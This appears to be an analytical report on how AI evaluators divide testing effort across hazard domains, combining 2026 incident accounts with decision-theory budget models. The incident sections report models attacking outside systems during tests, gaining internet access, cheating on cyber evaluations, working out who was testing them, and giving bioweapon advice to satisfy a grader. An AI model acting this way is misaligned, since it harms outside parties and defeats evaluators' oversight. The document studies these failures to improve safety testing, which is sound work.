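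Of the 19 actions that AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. By AISI's count, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, while Anthropic's review found about one such run in 23,500. The difference shows how strongly test conditions affect the rate of misbehavior, and it should not cause much alarm. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

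Internet access had been standard in these tests because real attackers have it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery, it could resume most evaluation activity, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

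The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September despite the new restrictions. OpenAI stopped work again, halting training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to the report.

AISI's incident caused only part of the decline in British testing. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, and AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had dropped that request by 11 October. The security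 repair and the diplomatic dispute therefore both affected AISI's testing in September, and their effects are hard to separate.

Some of the repair work began before the July incidents. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after the environments began to multiply faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating. The same month, it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. OpenAI and AISI had left similar gaps. All three had thought hard about what a model might do after a test, but much less about what it might do during one.

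The incidents also led to new tests. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems to complete its tasks, and in another test it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The investigation began with hacking but found a fault in training that could also matter for biology. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cyber simulations.

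AISI also kept testing during its pause. It examined GPT-6 Astra before release and reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card, published that month, had suggested the opposite, with Astra never attacking a forbidden target that Sol often attacked. The tests differ, so both results can be right, but anyone who relied on OpenAI's test alone would have thought Astra better behaved than Sol. The July incident probably prompted AISI's test.

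By December AISI had made its cyber testing harder by building Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median costs of $168 and $429 per success, which puts the computing for the 23 successful runs at about $7,000. That is very little compared with two months of work by several teams, so most of what AISI spent because of the July incident was people's time.

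Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran all of these evaluations without internet access. This makes the test safer but less like a real attack, and AISI can't compare the scores directly with older ones. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Similar errors had contributed to the July incident, but this one only made the result harder to interpret.

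### Biology, tested without an AI-enabled disaster

Vivid AI incidents alone don't explain how much effort testers put into biology. There is no known mass-casualty attack in which AI helped someone make a biological weapon, yet AISI included chemical and biological misuse from its first year, OpenAI measures the domain at every covered deployment, and the costly laboratory trial with novices took place in 2025.

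Testing effort grew again in September 2026. A Financial Times article, which The Irish Times ran as *Artificial intelligence*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were stepping up biological testing, access controls and other safeguards. People in the field expected biology to be the next domain, after cyber, in which models became dangerous. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops virology and other tests, anticipated a "Mythos moment" for biology, and possibly a real incident within a year.

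Biology is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The same article reports that concern grew after Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, so recent events did influence the increase, although they happened in another domain. Mythos is the more relevant of the two because it showed that a general model can become dangerous in a specialised field sooner than its developer expects, which could also happen in biology. The breach showed that a model may leave its test environment, which reveals almost nothing about whether it can help someone grow a virus.

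People who work on biological risk also have vivid memories to draw on. Several mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Sarin is a chemical weapon and the attack involved no AI, but the availability heuristic still applies because the attack makes it easy to picture a small group trying something similar.

Still, the slowness of laboratory work is a good reason to start testing early in biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio contrasted that slowness with the ease of detecting a jump in cyber ability. If a study takes months to plan and run, and new models appear every few months, a tester who waits for an alarming sign will get the answer too late.

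The extra money can buy only so much. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND noted that nobody can test the whole path to a biological weapon, because that would mean letting someone build one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI adds. Part of the increase also goes into safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Fable passes most biology and chemistry questions to an older model that the company considers safer.

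AISI published two studies of biological AI tools on 26 October. One examined whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to the tools would be less effective. Studies like these take months, so they probably began before the September increase and perhaps before the July incidents.

### The four signs, case by case

The table applies the four signs of skew to each case. "No data" means nobody publishes testing effort by domain over time, so outsiders have nothing to compare.

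| Case | Effort moves further than the evidence | Effort fades without new evidence | Effort drains equally exposed domains | Effort follows ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Unclear; OpenAI gave no earlier estimate of the harm | No; related tests were still in use after 17 months | No data | Yes; expert testers had doubts and staff had discussed the risk |
| OpenAI's response to the breach, 2026 | Probably not; Astra's test scores led to similar measures | Too early to tell | No data | Partly; general warnings existed |
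| Pauses at Anthropic and AISI, 2026 | Probably not; both had found real failures of their own | No; tests resumed after repairs | No data; AISI moved several teams to security | Yes, in part; both knew of related behaviour |
| Biology, to autumn 2026 | Possibly, so far as the breach raised concern | No; effort lasted for years without an attack | No data | Does not apply; no AI-enabled attack |

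The fourth sign appears most often, but some of the warnings were more specific than others. In the ChatGPT case, they concerned the model that OpenAI was about to release. AISI's warnings were more general. In March 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out of their isolation, and in April it reported that an agent inside a test environment had worked out which organisation was running it. On 21 July, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. These findings did not predict that an agent would try to deceive strangers on the internet, but they were reason enough to watch the runs live, which AISI was not doing.

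Anthropic's earlier system cards had also described both of the faults it later blamed: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic therefore knew its models might behave in these ways, but still relied largely on a single layer of protection. For both organisations, the late response looks more like a correction of earlier neglect than an overreaction.

Even without figures on effort, outsiders can check whether testers looked for the same weakness elsewhere. Anthropic reviewed its tests because of OpenAI's disclosure and found unauthorised access that had gone unnoticed since April. It also ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations outside cyber. It found several faulty setups in those evaluations or its cyber tests, none of which had led to harm beyond the test environment. This was a much better response to an incident elsewhere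 than that of the American homeowners who bought insurance because they saw a flood on television.

It is much harder to find out whether work on manipulation or biology lost staff to the security work. The titles of AISI's blog posts are a poor substitute for a budget, but they are public and mostly dated. AISI published nine posts from August through October 2026. Three were about its own incident, one was about similar behaviour in simulation, and two were about biology. None carried its "Human Influence" label, which covers persuasion and sycophancy. The last post with that label is from 8 June, but a gap of less than five months proves little, because AISI had earlier gone a full year without publishing one, from September 2024 to September 2025.

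## Methods for dividing a testing budget

Every division of testing effort implies a comparison between hazard domains, though planners rarely say how they made it. A company that spends three months testing for cyber risks and none testing for manipulation has acted as if more cyber testing were worth more than manipulation testing, even if no one calculated this. Decision theory offers a way to make the calculation explicit, which is useful even with rough inputs.

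### What one more test is worth

In the simplest case, a test is worth the chance that it changes a decision times the loss that the change avoids. Suppose a developer plans to release a model with ordinary safeguards. It estimates a one in ten chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, and expects that releasing such a model would do 1,000 units of harm, measured in lives or millions of dollars, for example. Before subtracting the cost of the test and any extra safeguards, a perfect test would be worth 100 units, and a test that finds the ability half the time would be worth 50.

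A test is worth less if the developer might ignore a bad result. If the developer would act on a bad result only half the time, the test is worth half as much. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If 90% of models are safe, the test wrongly flags 5% of those, and each false alarm causes 100 units of needless delay, the expected delay is 4.5 units per model tested.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing risk assessments by their value of information. They suggest finding the estimate whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the calculated risk, and the estimate on which experts' disagreement matters most. This is a good way to find where knowledge is poor, but reducing uncertainty is valuable only if it could change what someone does.

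A developer might apply its strictest safeguards whenever it puts the chance of a dangerous ability above 10%. In one domain, experts' estimates run from 20% to 60%, and in another from 5% to 15%. The first range is much wider, but all of it is above 10%, so narrowing it would not change the safeguards. A test in the second domain is more likely to affect the decision because the estimates there fall on both sides of the threshold.

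### Twelve months and three domains

Testers usually learn more in their first month of work in a domain than in their tenth. In a simple model of this, *x* months of testing will find a dangerous ability, if there is one, with probability 1 − exp(−*k*·*x*), where exp is the exponential function and *k* measures how easy the ability is to detect. If *k* is 0.5, the chance of finding it is 39% after one month, 63% after two and 86% after four.

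The value of testing in a domain is then *p*·*L*·(1 − exp(−*k*·*x*)), where *p* is the chance of an unnoticed dangerous ability and *L* is the loss avoided by finding it. A planner with a fixed number of months wants to divide them to maximize the total value across all domains. The table shows an invented example with 12 months and three domains.

| Domain | *p* | *L* | *k* | Return at the start, units per month | Best plan, months | Chance of finding the ability, if present | Units gained |
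|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 8.2 | 56% | 56 |
| B | 0.30 | 200 | 0.5 | 30 | 3.8 | 85% | 51 |
| C | 0.05 | 400 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The return on further testing is *p*·*L*·*k*·exp(−*k*·*x*), and the planner should put each day of work where this is highest. B comes first, at 30 units a month. After about 2.2 months its return has fallen to 10, the same as A's, and the planner then divides the time between them to keep their returns equal. At the end of the 12 months, both return about 4.4 units a month. C gets no time because it would have returned only 4 units a month at the start. The plan is worth about 107 units in total.

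Domain A gets two-thirds of the testing time because the possible loss there is large and the returns from testing fall slowly, since much remains to be found after each month. A is the hardest domain to test, and domain B is three times as likely to contain a problem, so a planner who favoured quick results would have kept testing B.

Suppose an incident doubles the estimate of *p* for B, from 0.3 to 0.6. The best plan becomes 7.0 months for A and 5.0 for B, which moves only about 1.2 months from A to B. Testers would already have found most of what they could find in B under the earlier plan, so doubling *p* justifies only a little more searching. The next table compares this plan with several others, using the original estimates.

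| Plan | Months in A, B and C | Units gained |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 8.2, 3.8, 0 | 107 |
| One month guaranteed to C | 7.3, 3.7, 1.0 | 106 |
| Best plan after the incident | 7.0, 5.0, 0 | 105 |
| Even split | 4, 4, 4 | 96 |
| Everything in A | 12, 0, 0 | 70 |
| Everything in B | 0, 12, 0 | 60 |

If the incident was misleading, the modest shift loses less than 2 units, while moving all 12 months into B loses 47. Even if the doubled estimate is correct, putting everything into B gives 120 units, compared with 160 under the best plan. In this example, the size of the shift matters more than whether the planner was right to react.

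The even split achieves 90% of the best plan's value. This partly supports the European Commission's fairly even tender, but only if the domains are similarly important. If the loss in domain A were ten times as large, the best plan would put all 12 months there, and an even split would achieve only 56% of that plan's value.

### How far to trust a zero

The decision to give C no testing time is the least reliable part of the plan. C would get some time if its *p* were 0.056 instead of 0.05, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unnoticed ability that precisely. If *p* were 0.1, C would get about two months, and if it were 0.5, nearly eight. An allocation of zero also tends to persist, because without testing there are no results to correct the estimate.

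Spending on better testing methods can free up time in a well-tested domain and bring a neglected one into the plan. If researchers doubled the ease of detection in B, B's time would fall from 3.8 months to 2.7, because testers would finish the useful work sooner. The same improvement in C would raise its time from zero to 1.2 months.

The formula treats months of work as interchangeable, but specialists' time is not, so the formula suits decisions about hiring better than decisions about next week's work. It also assumes that work in one domain provides no information about another, although research on sandbagging could make results in every domain more trustworthy.

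The formula also assumes that the first day of testing is the most productive. That is plausible for automated cyber tests, but a laboratory trial yields almost no information until it has recruited enough people. A planner who follows the formula too literally could give a domain that relies on such trials a little time at every release but never enough to learn anything.

### How severe a danger to test for

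Within a domain, testers must also decide whether to look for abilities that models may have now or for much more dangerous ones that may come later. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this choice. It places all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its illustrations. Each AI model has a true level of danger that testers can't see, and tests for anything above that level always come back negative.

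Tests can also miss dangers at or below the true level. How often they do depends on their sensitivity, which can vary along the scale. Testers report the highest level at which any test was positive. Because Bova and colleagues rule out false alarms, the reported level can be too low but never too high.

If sensitivity is a constant *r* and the true level is *Y*, the chance that testers miss everything above a level *y* is exp(−*r*·(*Y* − *y*)). If sensitivity varies, its integral from *y* to *Y* replaces *r*·(*Y* − *y*). The formula for months of testing has the same form. With constant sensitivity, each additional unit of the scale between *y* and *Y* reduces the chance of a miss by the same proportion. As models become more dangerous, the average underestimate approaches 1/*r*, so doubling the sensitivity halves the error.

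Bova and colleagues set a danger threshold at level 5 and compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. If danger rises by one level per period, the more sensitive set detects the crossing after half a period on average, and the less sensitive set after one and a half. The less sensitive set misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

The gap widens when both sets become nearly insensitive above level 6, as might happen if evaluators could not afford to develop harder tests. The stronger set then misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set about 40%. If the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both miss it more than 80% of the time. These figures only illustrate how the model works, but they show why testers need tests beyond a threshold as well as good tests just below it. Tests beyond the threshold give them further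 chances to notice a crossing they missed.

Testing only for severe dangers can delay detection. When Bova and colleagues swapped the sensitivities, so that tests were weak up to level 6 and strong above it, testers could not see danger rising towards the threshold and detected the crossing about one period later. They therefore recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for higher levels. They also find that starting late is expensive, because testers have less time to build the same tests and no earlier results from which to estimate how fast the danger is rising.

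One simulation models competition between developers. Companies pay for new tests at first, then cut back as competition intensifies. The estimates improve for a while because the early tests cover the levels that models are about to reach. Then models exceed the levels the tests cover, and the underestimate rises sharply just past the threshold. A run of accurate results is therefore weak evidence that a domain has enough funding for the next few years.

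The model has only one scale of danger, so it can't be used to divide money between biology and cyber. Bova and colleagues leave open how several such scales would relate to each other. They considered basing a case study on published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, but concluded that they could not infer the tests' sensitivity from real results. The model's assumption about false alarms is also too generous, and an AI system that deliberately underperforms would make tests less sensitive where they matter most.

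### Estimating the probabilities and losses

Planners need *p*, *L* and *k* for each domain, but no established method supplies them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. This is awkward for companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which requires state-of-the-art methods without defining them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the field as in its infancy, with work on scenarios often separate from work on their probabilities.

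Other industries have combined the two for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined those probabilities. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, works well when engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail, which is much harder for an AI model that people use for almost anything.

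SaferAI has adapted the approach to misuse. Murray and colleagues describe the method, which multiplies the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. They estimate the risk first without AI and then with it. To get the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps an attacker cannot avoid.

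Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps shows where testing would be most useful. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, with success rates of 80%, 50% and 10%, so the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises the overall rate only to 5%, while one that raises the last step from 10% to 30% triples it to 12%. Testing whether a model helps with the last step is therefore more useful, even if a test for the first step is already available.

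An early pilot tried to turn a benchmark score into one of these probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams' times on these tasks ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model could create working malware to use against a large company.

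The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance without AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the analysis left out two who had misunderstood it. Their estimates diverged widely, so the ranges are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating the danger.

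SaferAI's next, much larger attempt was *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The AI available in late 2025 raised the expected yearly damage in seven of the models and appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The apparent decrease was partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI.

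For all but one scenario, those estimators were Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different kinds of specialist, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Nine cybersecurity experts also assessed the remaining scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. On that scenario, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the human and AI estimates of how much AI raised the total risk differed more than tenfold in the most extreme case.

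The human estimates also had problems. Well-calibrated experts should usually give wider ranges when their answers are far from everyone else's. Some experts did, but others gave ranges almost unrelated to their distance from the group. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently because they hadn't considered that value. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

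Murray and colleagues ran a small check on the method by falsifying three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Experts can apparently catch gross errors in a familiar field. But one reviewer is very little evidence, and the result may not apply to the other domains, which have far fewer records of past attacks than cyber.

The time required from experts is another obstacle. For one scenario, each expert had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and a full exercise can take up to a month of part-time work. The models they were asked about may be out of date by the time they finish. In the nine scenarios, the best available performance was taken to be Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench, and much stronger models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, followed within months.

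These methods mainly help with *L*, the harm that would follow if a model had a given ability. A planner could use forecasts of benchmark scores to estimate *p*, the chance that the next model has the ability and nobody has noticed. Almost nobody has tried to measure *k*. One way would be to give testers a model with a hidden ability that the organizers know about, and record how long the testers take to find it. Without such trials, a planner can only guess whether testers would find much in another month of work on a domain.

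The inputs will also be better in some domains than in others. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover all four risks in the EU's Code, but they have tested it extensively only in cyber. They note that loss of control has no comparable baseline of risk without AI. Jackson and colleagues limited their discussion to cyber, CBRN and parts of loss of control, which leaves out manipulation. A planner who included only domains with published estimates would be treating the others as safe just because the research is missing.

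### Why coarse ratings can mislead

Assessors can use broad bands where precise estimates are impossible. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that each span roughly a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They begin with a systematic list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect, so they are less tempted to assess only the scenarios that people already talk about.

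Bands reflect uncertainty better than a precise guess, but they are too wide to settle a budget. In the invented example, if B's true *L* were ten times the estimate, B should get 3.8 more months. If it were a tenth of the estimate, B should get none, and C should get about one month. Overestimating *p* tenfold would have the same effect as overestimating *L* tenfold, but B's true *p* can't be ten times the estimate of 0.3, since no probability can exceed 1.

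Many organisations put the bands into a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating or a colour. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and that it can do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. He also argued that its categories are no basis for allocating resources, because they leave out how much each risk could be reduced and what that would cost.

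The first problem is that a risk just over the border between two bands can be rated above a risk with more expected deaths. Suppose that "medium" likelihood means 1–10% and "high" means more than 10%, while "medium" severity means 100–1,000 deaths. A risk with a 9% chance of killing 900 people is medium on both scales. A risk with an 11% chance of killing 110 people is medium in severity but high in likelihood, so it gets the higher rating, even though it has about 12 expected deaths and the first risk has 81.

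A risk matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. If each likelihood and severity band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by almost a factor of a hundred. Cox found matrices least reliable when the more severe risks are the less likely ones. AI hazards seem to fit that pattern, since they range from common frauds that do limited harm to unlikely mass-casualty attacks.

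Wisakanto and colleagues' approach has some of the same weaknesses because it also combines bands into overall risk levels. However, its written reasons make errors easier to find, and its bands have numerical limits, unlike a label such as "moderate". It can still help an assessor notice a neglected danger. To divide money, a planner would do better to keep the underlying ranges and ask what a test in each domain could change.

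### Minimums, reserves and triggers

A planner who distrusts the inputs can protect the plan with simple rules, such as guaranteeing every listed domain some testing. In the example, giving C one month instead of none lowers the total from 107 units to 106. But if C's true *p* is 0.5 instead of 0.05, that month is worth 36 units and might also reveal the error in the estimate.

A minimum set in months can still result in a useless test. Even the 2025 biology trial with novices was too small to give a precise answer, and a trial a quarter of its size would have revealed almost nothing. For domains that need human participants, one adequate study a year is probably better than a token test at each release. The rule should therefore specify the question the test must be able to answer, such as whether a model is clearly more persuasive than the last one.

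A second rule is to reserve some testing time for risks not on the list. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks, which have since been revised, and argued that they dealt mainly with dangers the companies already understood. They wrote that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important. Oil companies, for example, distinguish documented risks from unexpected ones, and investigate accidents and near misses to turn unexpected risks into documented ones.

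Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend including a buffer for unforeseen risks in the risk estimate, and the same reasoning supports a buffer in the testing schedule. Testers could use it to explore a new model without a fixed plan, follow up on a surprise, or respond to an incident without taking people from other domains, as the AI Security Institute had to do when it moved several teams to security in the summer of 2026.

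Keeping a reserve loses more than setting a minimum does. In the example, leaving one month idle loses about 4.6 units, because that month would otherwise have gone to A and B. Letting testers spend the reserve on ordinary work near the end of the period avoids most of this loss. Testers also need a rule for using the reserve earlier, or they will spend it on whichever hazard has the most alarming headline. A reasonable condition would be a written description of a path to harm that none of the listed domains covers, or evidence that an existing test has failed.

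With triggers, the third device, planners run a quick test first and a deeper one if the score rises. Triggers suit domains like C, where the danger is probably absent but would be serious if present. Suppose a quick test finds 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Before the test, *p* for C is 5%. If the test flags the model, *p* rises to about 30%, and the best plan gives C nearly six of the 12 months. If it does not, *p* falls to about 1%, and the planner can skip further testing of C with much less risk of missing a danger.

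The second result is reliable only if the cheap test rarely misses dangerous models. If it found just 40% of them, a negative result would lower *p* only from 5% to 3.4%, which would do little to justify skipping further tests. Testers can check for this by running the expensive test on a few randomly chosen models that scored low on the cheap one. This takes time on models that are probably safe, but it is the only way to learn how many dangerous ones the cheap test misses.

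The AI Security Institute designed its second tier of tests for cases where automated results suggested a relevant increase over the previous best models. A rule based only on the latest increase can miss a long series of increases that are each too small to trigger more testing. A fixed score, set in advance, would catch the total increase. The institute intended to define such scores for each of its capability thresholds, and OpenAI's framework already requires them for automated tests. A planner could use both rules to catch sudden jumps as well as slow growth.

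### Dividing work among testers and publishing it

Two testers who plan separately with the same estimates will make the same choices. If each had 12 months in the example, both would work on A and B and neither on C. If their work added up perfectly, the result would be worth 139 units, slightly less than the 144 from a coordinated plan that gave C about three months. But if both ran the same tests and learned the same things, the second tester would add nothing and the total would remain at 107. Agreeing on who runs which tests is therefore more valuable than agreeing on the exact shares.

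The case for dividing testing by domain is stronger when specialists are available, since a biosecurity group will detect biological dangers faster than a general team. A sensible arrangement would make one organisation responsible for each domain, so that it is clear who is accountable for a gap. That organisation would not need to do all the testing itself, but it would have to report when nobody was doing it. The AI Security Institute's early preference for work that others were not doing fits this approach, though it helps only if the institute can find out what others are doing.

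Some repeated testing is worth funding, as OpenAI's and the institute's conflicting results on Astra showed in September 2026. A strict ban on duplication would have allowed only one of the two tests. The second test was useful because the institute had designed it differently, so testers who share a domain should vary their methods.

Coordination would be much easier if testers published their effort by domain. A very short table could be enough. For each half-year, it might list the largest studies in every domain and give rounded figures for person-months and outside spending, with a separate line for work that serves several domains, such as research on sandbagging. It need not describe the tests. Over a few years, readers could see whether an incident had drawn effort away from other domains.

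Companies could make such a table flattering by labeling general engineering as biosecurity work, or by counting an inefficient team's hours as proof of commitment. Publishing effort might also lead them to spend money on whatever looks impressive. An outside auditor could check the labels, and the list of large studies would help readers judge whether the hours had produced anything. Even a flawed table would be better than counts of blog posts and benchmark questions.

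### The objection to using numbers

Many experienced testers would distrust this kind of arithmetic. Forecasters' estimates for the same biological event have differed by a factor of at least 200, and a formula that multiplies several such guesses may be worse than the judgement of someone who has worked with these models for years. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat numbers. A manager who wants more money for cyber can adjust the inputs until the formula gives it a larger share, and the result will look more objective than a plain request.

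Open judgement has the same problems, but they are harder to see. In the example, a tester who gives C no time implies that its *p*·*L* is below about 22 units. Once someone writes that down, a colleague can ask whether it is plausible. A manager can still manipulate written inputs, but others can see them. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their uncertain cyber estimates, arguing that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree.

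Collman and colleagues go further and argue that developers should state a number even when it is a guess, then update it. They argue that Anthropic could not justify leaving persuasion out of its commitments by saying the risk was poorly understood, though a well-supported claim that the risk was below a stated percentage would have been enough. They are not neutral about the results, since they believe honest estimates would show continued AI development to be reckless, but their point about persuasion holds even for someone who expects the risk to be small.

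The objection applies most strongly when a budget is calculated automatically from a single set of figures. A planner can avoid that by varying the inputs and checking which parts of the plan stay much the same. In the example, if each *p* in turn is three times too low or too high, B's share varies between 2.0 and 5.7 months, A's between 3.9 and 10, and C's between zero and 3.5.

The planner can be fairly confident that B should get at least two months and less than half the year, even just after an incident there. A should get a large share in every case, but the estimates are too uncertain to set that share to the nearest month. They are also too uncertain to show whether C should be tested at all, so the planner should run a short test there before committing the rest of the year.
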